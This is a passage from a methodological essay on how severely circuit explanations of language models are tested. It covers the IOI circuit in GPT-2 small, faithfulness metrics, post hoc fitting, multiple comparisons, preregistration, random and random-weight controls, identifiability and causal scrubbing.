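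Negative heads cause another kind of disagreement. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the full behaviour. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals, and split it into two scores. One measures how well the circuit performs the task, so a result above 100% is good. The other measures distance from the full model, so a circuit at 150% is as bad as one at 50%. Only the second goal fits a claim to explain how the model works. However, both scores use the logit difference, so a circuit could move most of its probability to unrelated words without changing either score.

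### When a task-specific score is justified

Zhang and Nanda defend the logit difference by arguing that a circuit study tries to isolate one behaviour. A head that raises the logits of all names equally would help the model produce "Mary" but play no part in choosing Mary over John, so it doesn't belong in an account of that choice. Its effect cancels out of the logit difference but not out of the probability of "Mary". KL divergence includes too much for this purpose, because GPT-2 small gives about half its probability on IOI prompts to words other than the right name, and a circuit would have to reproduce all of those preferences to get a perfect score.

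The defence succeeds if the claim is about the choice between two given answers. For example, a researcher can test the claim that "these heads make the model prefer the indirect object to the subject" without scoring other words. The original and contrast prompts can also both lead the model to predict a name, because the claim presupposes that it does.

The logit difference can't establish the broader claim that a circuit is sufficient to perform the task. To complete the sentence, the model has to output a name, and the logit difference doesn't show whether the circuit does. It also doesn't work well when there are more than two plausible answers. If a third person, Alice, is in the story, a circuit could give "Mary" a higher logit than "John" by the right margin and still output "Alice". A researcher who claims sufficiency should at least report the probability of the right answer and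 how often it is the circuit's top choice.

Reporting several scores takes little extra computation, because most of the computation goes into running the model. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it and regard agreement between scores as stronger evidence than any single score. They also expect the choice of score to matter less for confirming a circuit than for searching for one. However, agreement protects only against errors in the scoring. All the scores use the outputs of the same patched runs, so if a head does the same thing on both the prompt and its contrast, every score will show zero effect for that head.

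## How fitting the hypothesis to the results weakens a test

Post hoc fitting is shaping a proposed circuit to a set of results and then counting the same results as evidence for it. Good prompts, contrasts and scores don't make up for this. It can happen without dishonesty at nearly every step of the usual way of finding a circuit.

### Where a failed prediction can disappear

A typical study runs in a loop. The researcher patches components one at a time, picks the heads with large effects, looks at what they attend to, and gives each one a role that fits. She adds or drops heads until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, and reports the final score on the same kind of prompt she started with. Wang and colleagues worked in roughly this way on IOI, though they also ran several tests outside this loop.

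At each step, a result that counts against the hypothesis can become a reason to revise it.

| Step | Unwelcome result | Revision that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | An expected head has no effect | Change the contrast, the score or the cut-off |
| Looking at attention | The head attends to several things | Widen the label or add a qualifier |
| Assembling the circuit | Removing a supposedly vital class of heads does little harm | Add heads that compensate |
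| Scoring | The circuit recovers too little of the behaviour | Add more heads or change the ablation |
| Reporting | The circuit fails on some prompts | Define the task so that it excludes them |

Any of these revisions may be correct. But the result that led to a revision can't also test the revised hypothesis, because the researcher chose the revision to fit that result.

Labels are especially easy to adjust to fit the results. Apart from the start of the prompt, head 5.8 attends most to the token an induction head should attend to, but with a weight below 0.1. Wang and colleagues called it a "fuzzy" induction head. They did not say how low the weight would have to be for them to drop the label, so it is hard to say which attention pattern would have counted against it.

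### Were the backup heads an ad hoc repair?

Knocking out all three name movers should have greatly reduced the logit difference, but it barely did. This could have meant that the name movers matter less than the team thought. The team concluded instead that other heads take over, ran path patching again with the name movers knocked out, and added the eight backup heads to the circuit.

A repair is ad hoc if it rescues a hypothesis from a failed prediction without exposing it to any new test. Whether the repair here is ad hoc depends on which claim we mean.

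The claim that some heads compensate is well supported, because the team measured each head's direct effect on the output before and after the knockout. Several heads that had contributed slightly became the main contributors. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, switched from lowering the correct name's score to raising it.

The claim that these eight heads are backup *name movers* is weaker. The team chose them for their effect after the knockout, so that effect can't test the label. Their behaviour before the knockout can test it, because it played no part in the choice. Four of the heads didn't resemble name movers: 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both, 11.2 preferred the subject, which is the wrong answer, and 9.7 attended to the subject's second occurrence. These four did badly on a proper check, but all eight heads kept the label. Wang and colleagues add that the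 exact choice of backup heads hardly changes how the circuit behaves. That is reassuring about the circuit's score, but it also means the score can't show whether they chose the right heads.

The team also argues for the larger circuit on the grounds that it holds up better than the naive 13-head circuit when they remove a whole class of heads. But they added the backups because of what happened when they removed one of those classes, the name movers, so the larger circuit was almost bound to do better on that test. Removing random sets of heads repeats the experiment less obviously, although those sets will often include some name movers too. The greedy search is the study's most independent test of the additions, because it had no role in choosing the heads. It found about equally large failures in both circuits, so it doesn't support the additions.

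In the team's favour, the larger circuit had a worse faithfulness score than the naive one, so they weren't adding heads to improve that score. They also suggest that GPT-2 compensates because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. This guess can be tested, because if it is right, a similar model trained without dropout should compensate less.

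### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a researcher tries 20 hypotheses about a head, all of them false, and each has a 5% chance of passing her test. If the results are independent, all 20 fail with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so at least one passes 64% of the time. In general, with $k$ false hypotheses and a false-pass rate of $f$ for each,

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

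| False hypotheses tried | Chance that at least one passes at 5% each | Rate per test that keeps this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% |
| 60 | 95% | 0.08% |

The last column divides 5% by the number of hypotheses, which is known as the Bonferroni correction. It works even if the results aren't independent.

A researcher who reports only the hypothesis that passed will seem to have run a test with a severity of 0.95. *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) distinguishes the "computed" error rate, which ignores the search through the 20 hypotheses, from the "actual" one, which includes it. For the claim that at least one of them is true, the actual severity is 0.36.

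Hypotheses about the same head tend to pass or fail together when tested on the same prompts, so the chance of a false pass is smaller than the formula implies. Revising a hypothesis in response to the results raises that chance. A researcher who sees where her hypothesis failed can write the next one to fit, and if she scores it on the same data, it will pass whether or not it is true.

### Using the same data twice

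One remedy is not to count a result as evidence for a hypothesis it helped to build. Philosophers have argued about such rules since the nineteenth century, when William Whewell claimed that a theory earns special credit by predicting new facts and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes mainly impress the uninformed. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, reviews the later debate. In the best-known modern version, John Worrall's, evidence supports a theory if the theory implies it and nobody used it to construct the theory. The date of a discovery doesn't matter under this rule, so Mercury's odd orbit, which astronomers knew about long before Einstein explained it, can still support his theory if he didn't use it to build the theory.

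Mayo thinks the rule excludes too much. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, nineteen callers claimed responsibility, all after the first news reports. Few people believed them, since anyone who had heard the news could make such a claim, guilty or not. But the investigators also fitted their hypothesis to known evidence. They read an identification number on a piece of the van's frame, traced the van to the man who had rented it, and counted the same piece of steel as evidence against him. It was still good evidence, because a number on the wreckage would rarely lead to a van that had nothing to do with the explosion.

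Mayo therefore judges a procedure for building hypotheses from data by how often it produces a false one. Someone who measures a table with a good ruler will always end up with a hypothesis that fits the reading, and it will seldom be far wrong. Someone who searches through many factors and reports the most impressive correlation will also nearly always have a hypothesis that passes, but it will often be wrong. Mayo (2020) calls Worrall's rule the most promising version of the demand for new evidence, though "far too vague as it stands".

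Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) tie the danger to overfitting, or matching chance features of one dataset that won't recur in the next. They suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only if the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. They also doubt that severity can separate good reuse of data from bad. As Mayo describes their objection, if her criterion permits the ruler, it seems to permit the search for correlations too. She answers that they judge only the final hypothesis and ignore the procedure that produced it. Steele and Werndl, in *Model-Selection Theory*, also argue that a flat ban on reusing data is too crude. Their example comes from climate science, where researchers calibrate models on data and then want to know how far the same data support the models' predictions.

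These views lead to different judgments of a circuit that a researcher found and scored on the same dataset. Suppose she picks 26 attention heads based on their effects on 1,000 templated prompts, adjusts the set of heads, and reports that it recovers 87% of the logit difference on those prompts.

Under Worrall's rule, the 87% doesn't support her choice of heads if she used it to decide which ones to keep. Applied to the published IOI study, the rule would exclude the knockout as evidence for the backup heads. It would admit the calculation from the name movers' weights, the checks on random tokens and the prompts that repeat both names. The rule is easy to apply and needs no probabilities, but it is too strict about relevance. Patching measures how much head 9.9 matters in much the same way as a ruler measures a table. A large effect over 1,000 prompts is good evidence that the head matters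 on such prompts, even if the same result first drew attention to it. (The researcher will slightly overstate the effects of the heads she picks, because picking the largest of 144 noisy estimates favours the ones that noise has raised.)

Mayo's approach allows the same results to suggest and support a claim that a head is relevant, but not a claim about the head's role. Researchers who patch a head, look at its attention pattern and then name its role will almost always find some label, because nearly any attention pattern suggests one. Unlike a ruler, whose markings keep false lengths rare, this procedure has no step known to keep false labels rare. The results that suggested a label therefore give it little support, at least until someone measures how often such labels are wrong.

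Hitchcock and Sober's concern applies to the choice of heads. There are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to pick 26 heads out of 144, so a search could pick heads that fit chance features of the 1,000 prompts. If it did, the circuit would score lower on another 1,000 prompts from the same templates. But those new prompts would not expose a wrong label that happens to fit every template. Overfitting to particular names is probably the smaller risk in a circuit study, since researchers can generate as many names as they like.

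Mayo's standard seems right, but it depends on an error rate that circuit researchers rarely know. Until they know it, Worrall's rule is a sensible default for claims about roles.

### How far the choice of analysis changes the result

To correct for a search, one has to know how many alternatives the researcher could have tried. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried to measure how much depends on this freedom for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale listed seven choices that an analyst has to make and took every option from published code:

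- seven objectives for finding the circuit
- seven kinds of ablation
- four kinds of contrast prompt, for the five ablations that use them
- four scores
- three thresholds for how good a circuit has to be
- two variants of the prompts
- five random samples of prompts

These combine into 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed every time because of a bug in the library, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit.

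A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement like those a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statement gives the circuit's dominant layers (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications produce different statements. Before the main run, Mahale decided to count a rate above 20% as instability.

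| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs of specifications | 73.2% |
| Pairs that use the same score | 59.4% |
| Pairs with circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| The same, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of matching sizes, compared within each size | 42.3% |
| The same, with statements about layers only | 38.2% |

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28%. In total, 3,620 specifications pointed to early layers and 3,299 to late ones. An analyst who preferred either answer could find thousands of combinations of published settings that support it. The choice of score mattered most. Fixing the random sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so drawing more prompts of the same kind would have done almost nothing to reduce the disagreement.

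Most of the 73% comes from differences in circuit size, so the rate falls to about 27% when size is fixed. That 27% is an average over sizes with very different rates. All circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections gave the same statement, while at each smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

Up to 200 connections, random circuits of equal size were on average even less stable than the discovered ones, so the discovery methods do find something. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits were more stable, because a large random circuit touches nearly every component and so nearly always produces the same statement. Mahale had registered the hypothesis that discovered circuits would be indistinguishable from random ones and reports that it failed.

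A natural objection is that the circuits may differ in their connections but do the same job, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. The median pair in Mahale's study shared only 4% of its connections. To see whether the circuits behaved alike, Mahale compared which prompts each one got right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts. Two circuits that were each right on 72% of prompts, independently of each other, would agree almost as often, since $0.72^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.597$. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

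$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.015, which Mahale takes as proof that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

That reading is fair for mid-sized circuits but less convincing for the smallest and largest. The smallest circuits got only about half of the prompts right, the same as guessing between two names, so many of them probably don't perform the task at all. They also weigh heavily in the averages, because circuits of just ten connections make up over half of the same-size comparisons. The largest circuits were right on 95% of prompts and agreed on 92%, so for them a low kappa means only that their few errors fell on different prompts.

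Useless circuits could survive because the threshold rule discarded almost nothing under some scores. It discarded 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much behaviour is lost when the circuit is removed. It discarded 63% of those that used KL divergence, 68% of those that used logit difference, and 78% of those that used sufficiency, which usually measures what the circuit achieves alone. As a result, circuits scored by comprehensiveness make up 52% of the survivors, compared with 25% of the original design.

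Mahale is the study's only author, tested one model on one task, and discarded more than half of the specifications run. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The flip rate also gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas two real analysts would tend to choose popular settings and might disagree less often. "Early layers" and "late layers" also contradict each other less sharply than Mahale suggests. The published IOI circuit detects the repeated name in early layers and copies the answer in late ones, so two analysts could each have found half of it. These points make the exact percentages doubtful, but they don't justify reporting one specification and leaving out the others.

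### Fixing the plan in advance

A researcher preregisters a study by publishing a dated plan of her hypotheses, methods and analyses before she collects the results. In a circuit study, the plan could specify an attention head, its proposed role, the prompts, the metric and the score below which the claim fails.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration using Mayo's concept of severity. According to Rubin's (2025) account of the argument in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, a preregistered plan lets readers compare what the researcher intended with what she reported and so judge how easily a false claim could have passed. Suppose she plans three tests with a 5% error rate each and reports only the one that worked. The chance of at least one false pass is 14%, so the severity is 0.86, not the 0.95 her report implies. Without the plan,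 readers wouldn't know about the other two tests.

Rubin accepts this for a plan that the researcher treats as fixed, but he has two objections to the broader case. One is that it depends on Mayo's idea of severity. Popper measured the severity of a test by

$$\frac{P(e \mid h, b)}{P(e \mid b)}$$

where $e$ is the evidence, $h$ the hypothesis and $b$ the background knowledge. Nothing in this ratio depends on how the researcher arrived at $h$ or how many other hypotheses she tried, so a preregistered plan adds nothing to it. Popper relied on other scientists to criticise the result. Rubin is right about the formula, but a reader who wants to know how often the patching loop produces wrong labels can't learn that from Popper's ratio.

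Rubin's more serious objection is that nobody can calculate a test's severity if researchers may depart from their plan, just as if they had never registered one. Advocates of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison" and allow departures for good reasons, such as a violated statistical assumption. But an error rate describes how a procedure would perform over many repetitions, and different repetitions could prompt different changes to the plan. The procedure therefore includes an unknown number of possible tests, even if the researcher followed her plan exactly this time. Rubin cites surveys from five fields in which, on average, about three-quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans. Lakens proposes that other researchers can judge a departure by checking the results of the other defensible analyses, but Rubin answers that this ignores the changes that other samples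 would have prompted.

This objection is weaker for circuit studies than for psychology. Rubin accepts that a fixed plan can work in industrial quality control, where the testers know their process well. A circuit researcher is in a similar position. She writes her own prompts, can run the same code on the same weights as often as she likes, and can try out a plan on spare prompts first. If something goes wrong, she can write a new plan and run it on new prompts. When one of the discovery objectives crashed, Mahale did not fix it and reported the gap.

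However, fixing a plan in advance doesn't help if its test is easy to pass. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained small transformers to track nested brackets and set numerical pass marks for an explanation before analysing the models. One mark required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of intervening on each component. McCann originally planned to predict these effects with a gradient approximation, but in three of the five models the predictions correlated negatively with the measurements. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, and the correlation rose above 0.9995.

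The new method had to succeed because, apart from small numerical errors, its predictions mathematically equal the measured effects, whatever explanation one has of the model. McCann acknowledges this and tells readers not to take the passes as evidence that the explanation is right. Another test compared the model's weights with those in the explanation, which McCann had built from the same weights, so it couldn't fail either. The only substantive test within a single model compared outputs, and the error was 1.74 times the permitted value. When McCann carried predictions over from one trained model to another, where failure was possible, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. Publishing the pass marks in advance made these failures harder to hide but did not make the trivial tests severe.

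### Error bounds for a researcher who keeps looking

Circuit researchers often check results as they come in, stop when the evidence looks strong enough, or go looking for failures. These habits make ordinary error bounds invalid. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes bounds that allow for them. The method works as follows:

1. The researcher declares what she wants to estimate: a distribution of prompts, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. For patching, the score is the normalised effect, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The target is the average score over both distributions.
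2. She allows for a limited sample. If she fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and accepts an error probability of $\delta$, the margin of error is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 2,000 tests and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.030.
3. She allows for repeated checking by dividing $\delta$ among all the moments when she might stop. Test number $n$ gets $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. Using $\delta_n$ in the formula above raises the margin at 2,000 tests to 0.070, but she can now look after every test and stop whenever she likes.
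4. She narrows the margin with a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who bets against one candidate value for the average. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever turns 1 dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore rule out every value against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. When scores vary little, wrong values fall quickly.
5. She can look for failures. For example, she draws 70% of interventions from the declared distribution and 30% from wherever she suspects trouble. She then weights each result by its probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. Failures that she sampled too often count for less, and no weight exceeds $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$.
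6. If she picks the best of several candidates, she divides $\delta$ by their number. With 20 candidates, the margin of 0.070 grows to only 0.075.

Asiaee applied the method to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. All recovered between 96% and 97% of the clean behaviour, and betting reduced the margin at 2,000 tests to about 0.005. Establishing that the 13-head circuit recovered more than 90% took 102 tests with betting and 1,875 without it. Looking for failures was less useful for confirming a good score. In an experiment on image classifiers, it roughly doubled the tests needed to certify one accurate simplified network, from 64 to 131.

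The IOI result also shows that a circuit can have a certified score while explaining little about the mechanism. The smallest circuit contains only the three name movers, and it needed just 110 tests to pass 90%. Restoring these heads, which write the answer, brings the answer back but doesn't explain how the model chose the name. Asiaee makes the same distinction more generally, writing that the method helps to estimate a quantity reliably but can't establish that the quantity captures the causal structure of interest. Limiting each score to between 0 and 1 creates another problem, because a patch that restores twice the normal logit difference then counts as a perfect recovery. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit overshoots on many prompts, which a limited score would hide.

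The guarantee covers an average that the researcher declares in advance. If, halfway through, she compares the logit difference with the probability of the right name and keeps the one that gives the better result, steps 2 to 5 don't account for that choice, and she has to count both scores as candidates in step 6. The steps don't test her labels for the heads, since the certified average is the same whatever roles she gives them.

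## Measuring how often a test accepts a false claim

Circuit researchers seldom know how often their procedures produce false claims, but they can often find out by experiment. A researcher can run claims she knows to be false through her test and count how many pass.

### Known-false and known-true controls

A known-false control is a claim deliberately built to be false, such as "these 26 randomly chosen heads carry out the IOI task". If a researcher tests $N$ of these and $F$ of them pass, the estimated false-pass rate is $F/N$. The severity of a pass is then about $1 - F/N$ against rival claims that resemble the controls. If the test gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the severity is about the share of controls that score worse than the claim being tested.

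Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they calculated how often a head would copy a name it attended to. The figure for the name mover heads was informative because they also gave the much lower figure for an average head.

A few controls can't show that a test's false-pass rate is low. If the rate is $f$, the test rejects all $N$ independent controls with probability $(1-f)^N$. Since $0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$, a test that rejects 16 out of 16 controls could still have a false-pass rate of 17%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the test has to reject 59 out of 59.

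A test that rejects everything has a false-pass rate of 0, so a researcher also needs controls known to be true. Suppose a test passes 5% of false claims. If it passes 90% of true ones, a pass is 18 times as probable for a true claim as for a false one. If it passes only 5% of true claims, a pass gives no evidence that a claim is true. True controls are harder to obtain than false ones because nobody has a complete account of how a trained language model does anything. Researchers usually build a small network with a mechanism they chose and use that as the true control.

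| Control | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuit of equal size | Researchers can draw thousands from the model they are studying | It tests the choice of components but not their labels |
| Model with random weights | Researchers can repeat their whole search on it | It can't do the task |
| Model with a built-in circuit | It supplies true claims as well as false ones | It is tiny and may be easier to explain than a trained model |

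### Strict tests of six circuits

Shi and colleagues used two of these controls. They tested six circuits, two of which were built into models made with Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights. One of these models reverses a short sequence, and the other computes the proportion of characters that are "x". The remaining four circuits came from published studies: IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and Docstring and Induction in much smaller transformers. The Induction circuit continues repeated sequences, so after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it should predict "ley".

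Shi and colleagues first ran three strict tests, each of which compares a circuit with an ideal:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. The team allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: after the researcher knocks out the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a superfluous one. To get superfluous connections for comparison, the team added a random path to the circuit and removed one of its connections. A real connection had to have a larger effect than 90% of these.

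| Circuit | Share of prompts where it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both models | Always tied | Pass by design | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (0.000) | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

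In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the data merely fail to reject that hypothesis. The caption of the paper's results table defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, and the wording is the same in the version that Shi and colleagues published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. This can't be right, because the IOI circuit has a cross for equivalence, yet it outscored the model on 24% of prompts, far from the half expected under equivalence. The appendix also counts retaining the null hypothesis as passing the independence test.

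This arrangement makes a circuit more likely to pass when there is less data. With 20 prompts, the equivalence test rejects a circuit only if the circuit outscores the model on at most 3 of them or at least 17. A circuit that outscores the model on 24% of prompts in the long run, as the IOI circuit seems to, would pass 74% of the time. With 100 prompts, it would pass only 4% of the time. So if we know only that a circuit passed, the severity against a circuit this bad is 0.26 with 20 prompts and 0.96 with 100. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit.

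The failures in the table are therefore better established than the passes. The Induction circuit is the only discovered circuit that passed the independence test, and its dataset contained just 40 sequences of 300 tokens. To find out whether the test could have detected a problem, someone could delete a vital head from the circuit and run the test again.

The independence test has another weakness that more data wouldn't fix. Suppose that after the knockout, the rest of the model still does the task, and does it equally well on every prompt. Its score is then constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so the circuit passes even though the model didn't need it.

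The built-in circuits don't help validate the equivalence test. A Tracr circuit performs exactly like its model, so the circuit never outscores the model, and applied mechanically, the test would reject a perfect circuit. Shi and colleagues note that the test can't handle ties. They count these circuits as passing because they are correct by design, so no true control has gone through the test.

For minimality, the null hypothesis is that each connection matters, so a circuit again passes when the test fails to reject that hypothesis. The team also applied the Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested. Rejecting the hypothesis would reveal a fault in the circuit, so the correction makes each superfluous connection harder to detect. The paper contradicts itself about the Docstring circuit. The main text describes it as minimal, but according to the appendix, only the Induction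 and Tracr circuits are minimal, and fewer than half of the Docstring connections stand out from the superfluous ones.

The IOI and greater-than circuits failed the test despite this leniency. The team could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. All 26 heads in the IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' looser minimality test.

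### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Two further tests accept a circuit only if there is enough evidence for it. The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits, and the partial necessity test compares the damage from knocking out the circuit with the damage from knocking out random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by taking random walks through the model from input to output and combining the paths until they had enough connections. They used 100 random circuits for each comparison.

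A circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of the 100 random circuits, which is enough to conclude at the 5% level that it beats more than 90% of all such circuits. A known-false control, here another random circuit of the same size, is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 circuits, so it passes with probability 5/101, or about 5%. The test therefore has a severity of about 0.95 against the rival hypothesis that the circuit is an arbitrary part of the model.

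This figure applies only if nobody searched for the circuit. If a researcher drew 20 random circuits, kept the most faithful and tested it against 100 new ones, that circuit would pass about 60% of the time. Researchers find real circuits by searching, so a fair comparison needs random circuits selected by a similar search.

The four discovered circuits did well on the sufficiency test. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the Induction and Docstring circuits beat random ones containing 30%. But a random circuit can fail by omitting a single vital connection, so these results are less impressive than they sound. If a mechanism needs 25 connections and a random circuit includes each independently with probability 0.9, the circuit includes all 25 with probability $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%.

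Shi and colleagues use the same reasoning to make a sharper prediction. If a model does the task only through the proposed circuit, random circuits should match the proposed one about as often as they happen to contain it. The results roughly follow this pattern, more closely for the Induction circuit than for the Docstring circuit.

A random circuit is also an implausible rival, since nobody proposes one as an explanation. The naive 13-head version is a more serious rival to the IOI circuit. It reproduced the model's average score more closely than the full circuit did, and it would presumably beat random circuits easily too. Beating random circuits also doesn't support the roles that a study assigns to its heads, because the heads in a random circuit have no assigned roles.

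In the partial necessity test, knocking out any of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out random circuits from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, this held for all but Docstring. For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the circuit did even more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement activations came from contrast prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Replacing every activation with one from a contrast prompt makes the model answer that prompt, whereas replacing only some leaves it with a mixture of two prompts. The team concludes that knockout damage alone can't show whether a circuit is good.

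### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers ran a very large number of comparisons without correcting for them, to show how easily this produces false positives.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem. They took BERT, an older language model, replaced its trained weights with random ones, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in which its internal activity varied were correlated with whether a review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's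 internal activity, and the probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

The probe detects real information in the network's activity. Even a random network represents "wonderful" and "dreadful" differently, and a classifier can learn to use that difference. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes the sentiment of a review, because it has never been trained.

As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the analysis on the same architecture with random weights and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. For example, if training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 random versions. When the team applied this type of test to probes, it removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the effect sizes. They still call passing it "a very low bar".

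Random weights have one big advantage over random circuits as a control, because a researcher can rerun her whole procedure on the random network, including the search and the labelling. But GPT-2 small with random weights has no consistent preference for Mary over John, so there is no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce, and calculating a score such as "87% of the logit difference" would require dividing by a number close to zero. The control is easier to apply to the labels. If a researcher looked at attention patterns from a random network without knowing their source and found a role for most of the heads, her labels for the trained network would lose much of their value.

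Méloux and colleagues also survey earlier results on methods closer to circuit analysis. Méloux and others (2025) exhaustively searched toy networks and found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the weights were random. Sutter and others (2025) studied causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for a part of the network's activity to match each of its variables, and checks that changing this activity has the effect the algorithm predicts. They proved that existing methods of this kind can in general produce explanations for random networks.

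A proof that this can happen doesn't establish how often it happens in the searches researchers usually run. But it does mean that the more ways a researcher has to match an algorithm's variables to a network's activity, the less a successful match counts in favour of the algorithm.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation is identifiable if the possible observations distinguish it from the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues think a lack of identifiability is the main reason interpretability methods so often give unstable or spurious results.

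A toy example shows how it arises in a circuit study. Suppose a tiny network has three hidden units that all detect the same feature, and each adds 2 to a total when the feature is present. The network answers yes if the total exceeds 1 and no otherwise. A researcher looks for circuits by keeping some units and setting the others to zero. All seven circuits that keep at least one unit give the network's answer on every input.

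All seven versions of the claim "these units are enough to give the network's answers" are true, but six of the seven versions of "these are all the units the network uses" are false. A test that measures accuracy passes all six, so its false-pass rate is 100% no matter how many inputs the researcher tries.

Méloux and colleagues describe an interpretability task by three choices: which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. For an explanation $e$, the average error over questions $q$ is

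$$L(e) = E_q\big[D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where $D$ is the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error. In the toy example, the researcher can achieve this by changing $D$. If she compares totals instead of answers, only the circuit with all three units reaches the network's total of 6. She can also ask more questions, such as what happens if unit 1 is switched off. A circuit consisting of unit 1 alone predicts that the answer becomes no, but the network still answers yes. Wang and colleagues' completeness test asks questions of this kind.

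The same distinction applies to the claims in the IOI study. The effect of patching head 9.9 on the average logit difference has one correct value, which a researcher can estimate to any desired precision. The claim that this head is where the model selects the name is stronger, and Méloux and colleagues argue that such claims aren't identifiable when a model has redundant routes to the same answer. GPT-2 small has such routes, since other heads take over when the name movers are removed.

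They concede that identifiability is only an analogy for now, because nobody has yet cast interpretability as a formal problem of statistical inference. A lack of identifiability also can't be the only source of instability, since Wu and colleagues reduced the variation between circuits from different samples of prompts just by computing the scores more carefully. If the model really has two routes, two circuits that both pass may both be correct, and the false claim is that either of them is *the* circuit.

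### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that, unlike a faithfulness score, depends on the components' labels. A researcher states what each important component represents. If the labels are right, replacing a component's activation with its activation on another input should not hurt the model's performance, as long as what the component represents has the same value for both inputs.

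Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. The test then works as follows:

1. Draw a random input, such as (5, 6, 7), and note the correct answer.
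2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component with a role in the hypothesis, find the value it should represent on this input. Then draw another input with the same value at random, and take the component's activation from there. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation may come from (8, 0, 4).
3. For each irrelevant component, take the activation from any random input.
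4. Do the same for whatever feeds into each component, until every path reaches the input. A single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.
5. Average the model's loss (its prediction error) over many runs. The score is 100% if this equals the model's normal loss, and 0% if it equals the loss when someone shuffles the correct answers at random.

A more specific hypothesis usually leads to more swaps and so has more chances to fail. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, the team tested three claims, one about which heads pass information to the output and two about how those heads compute it. The general claim scored 88% with one of the detailed claims added, 84% with the other, and 72% with both.

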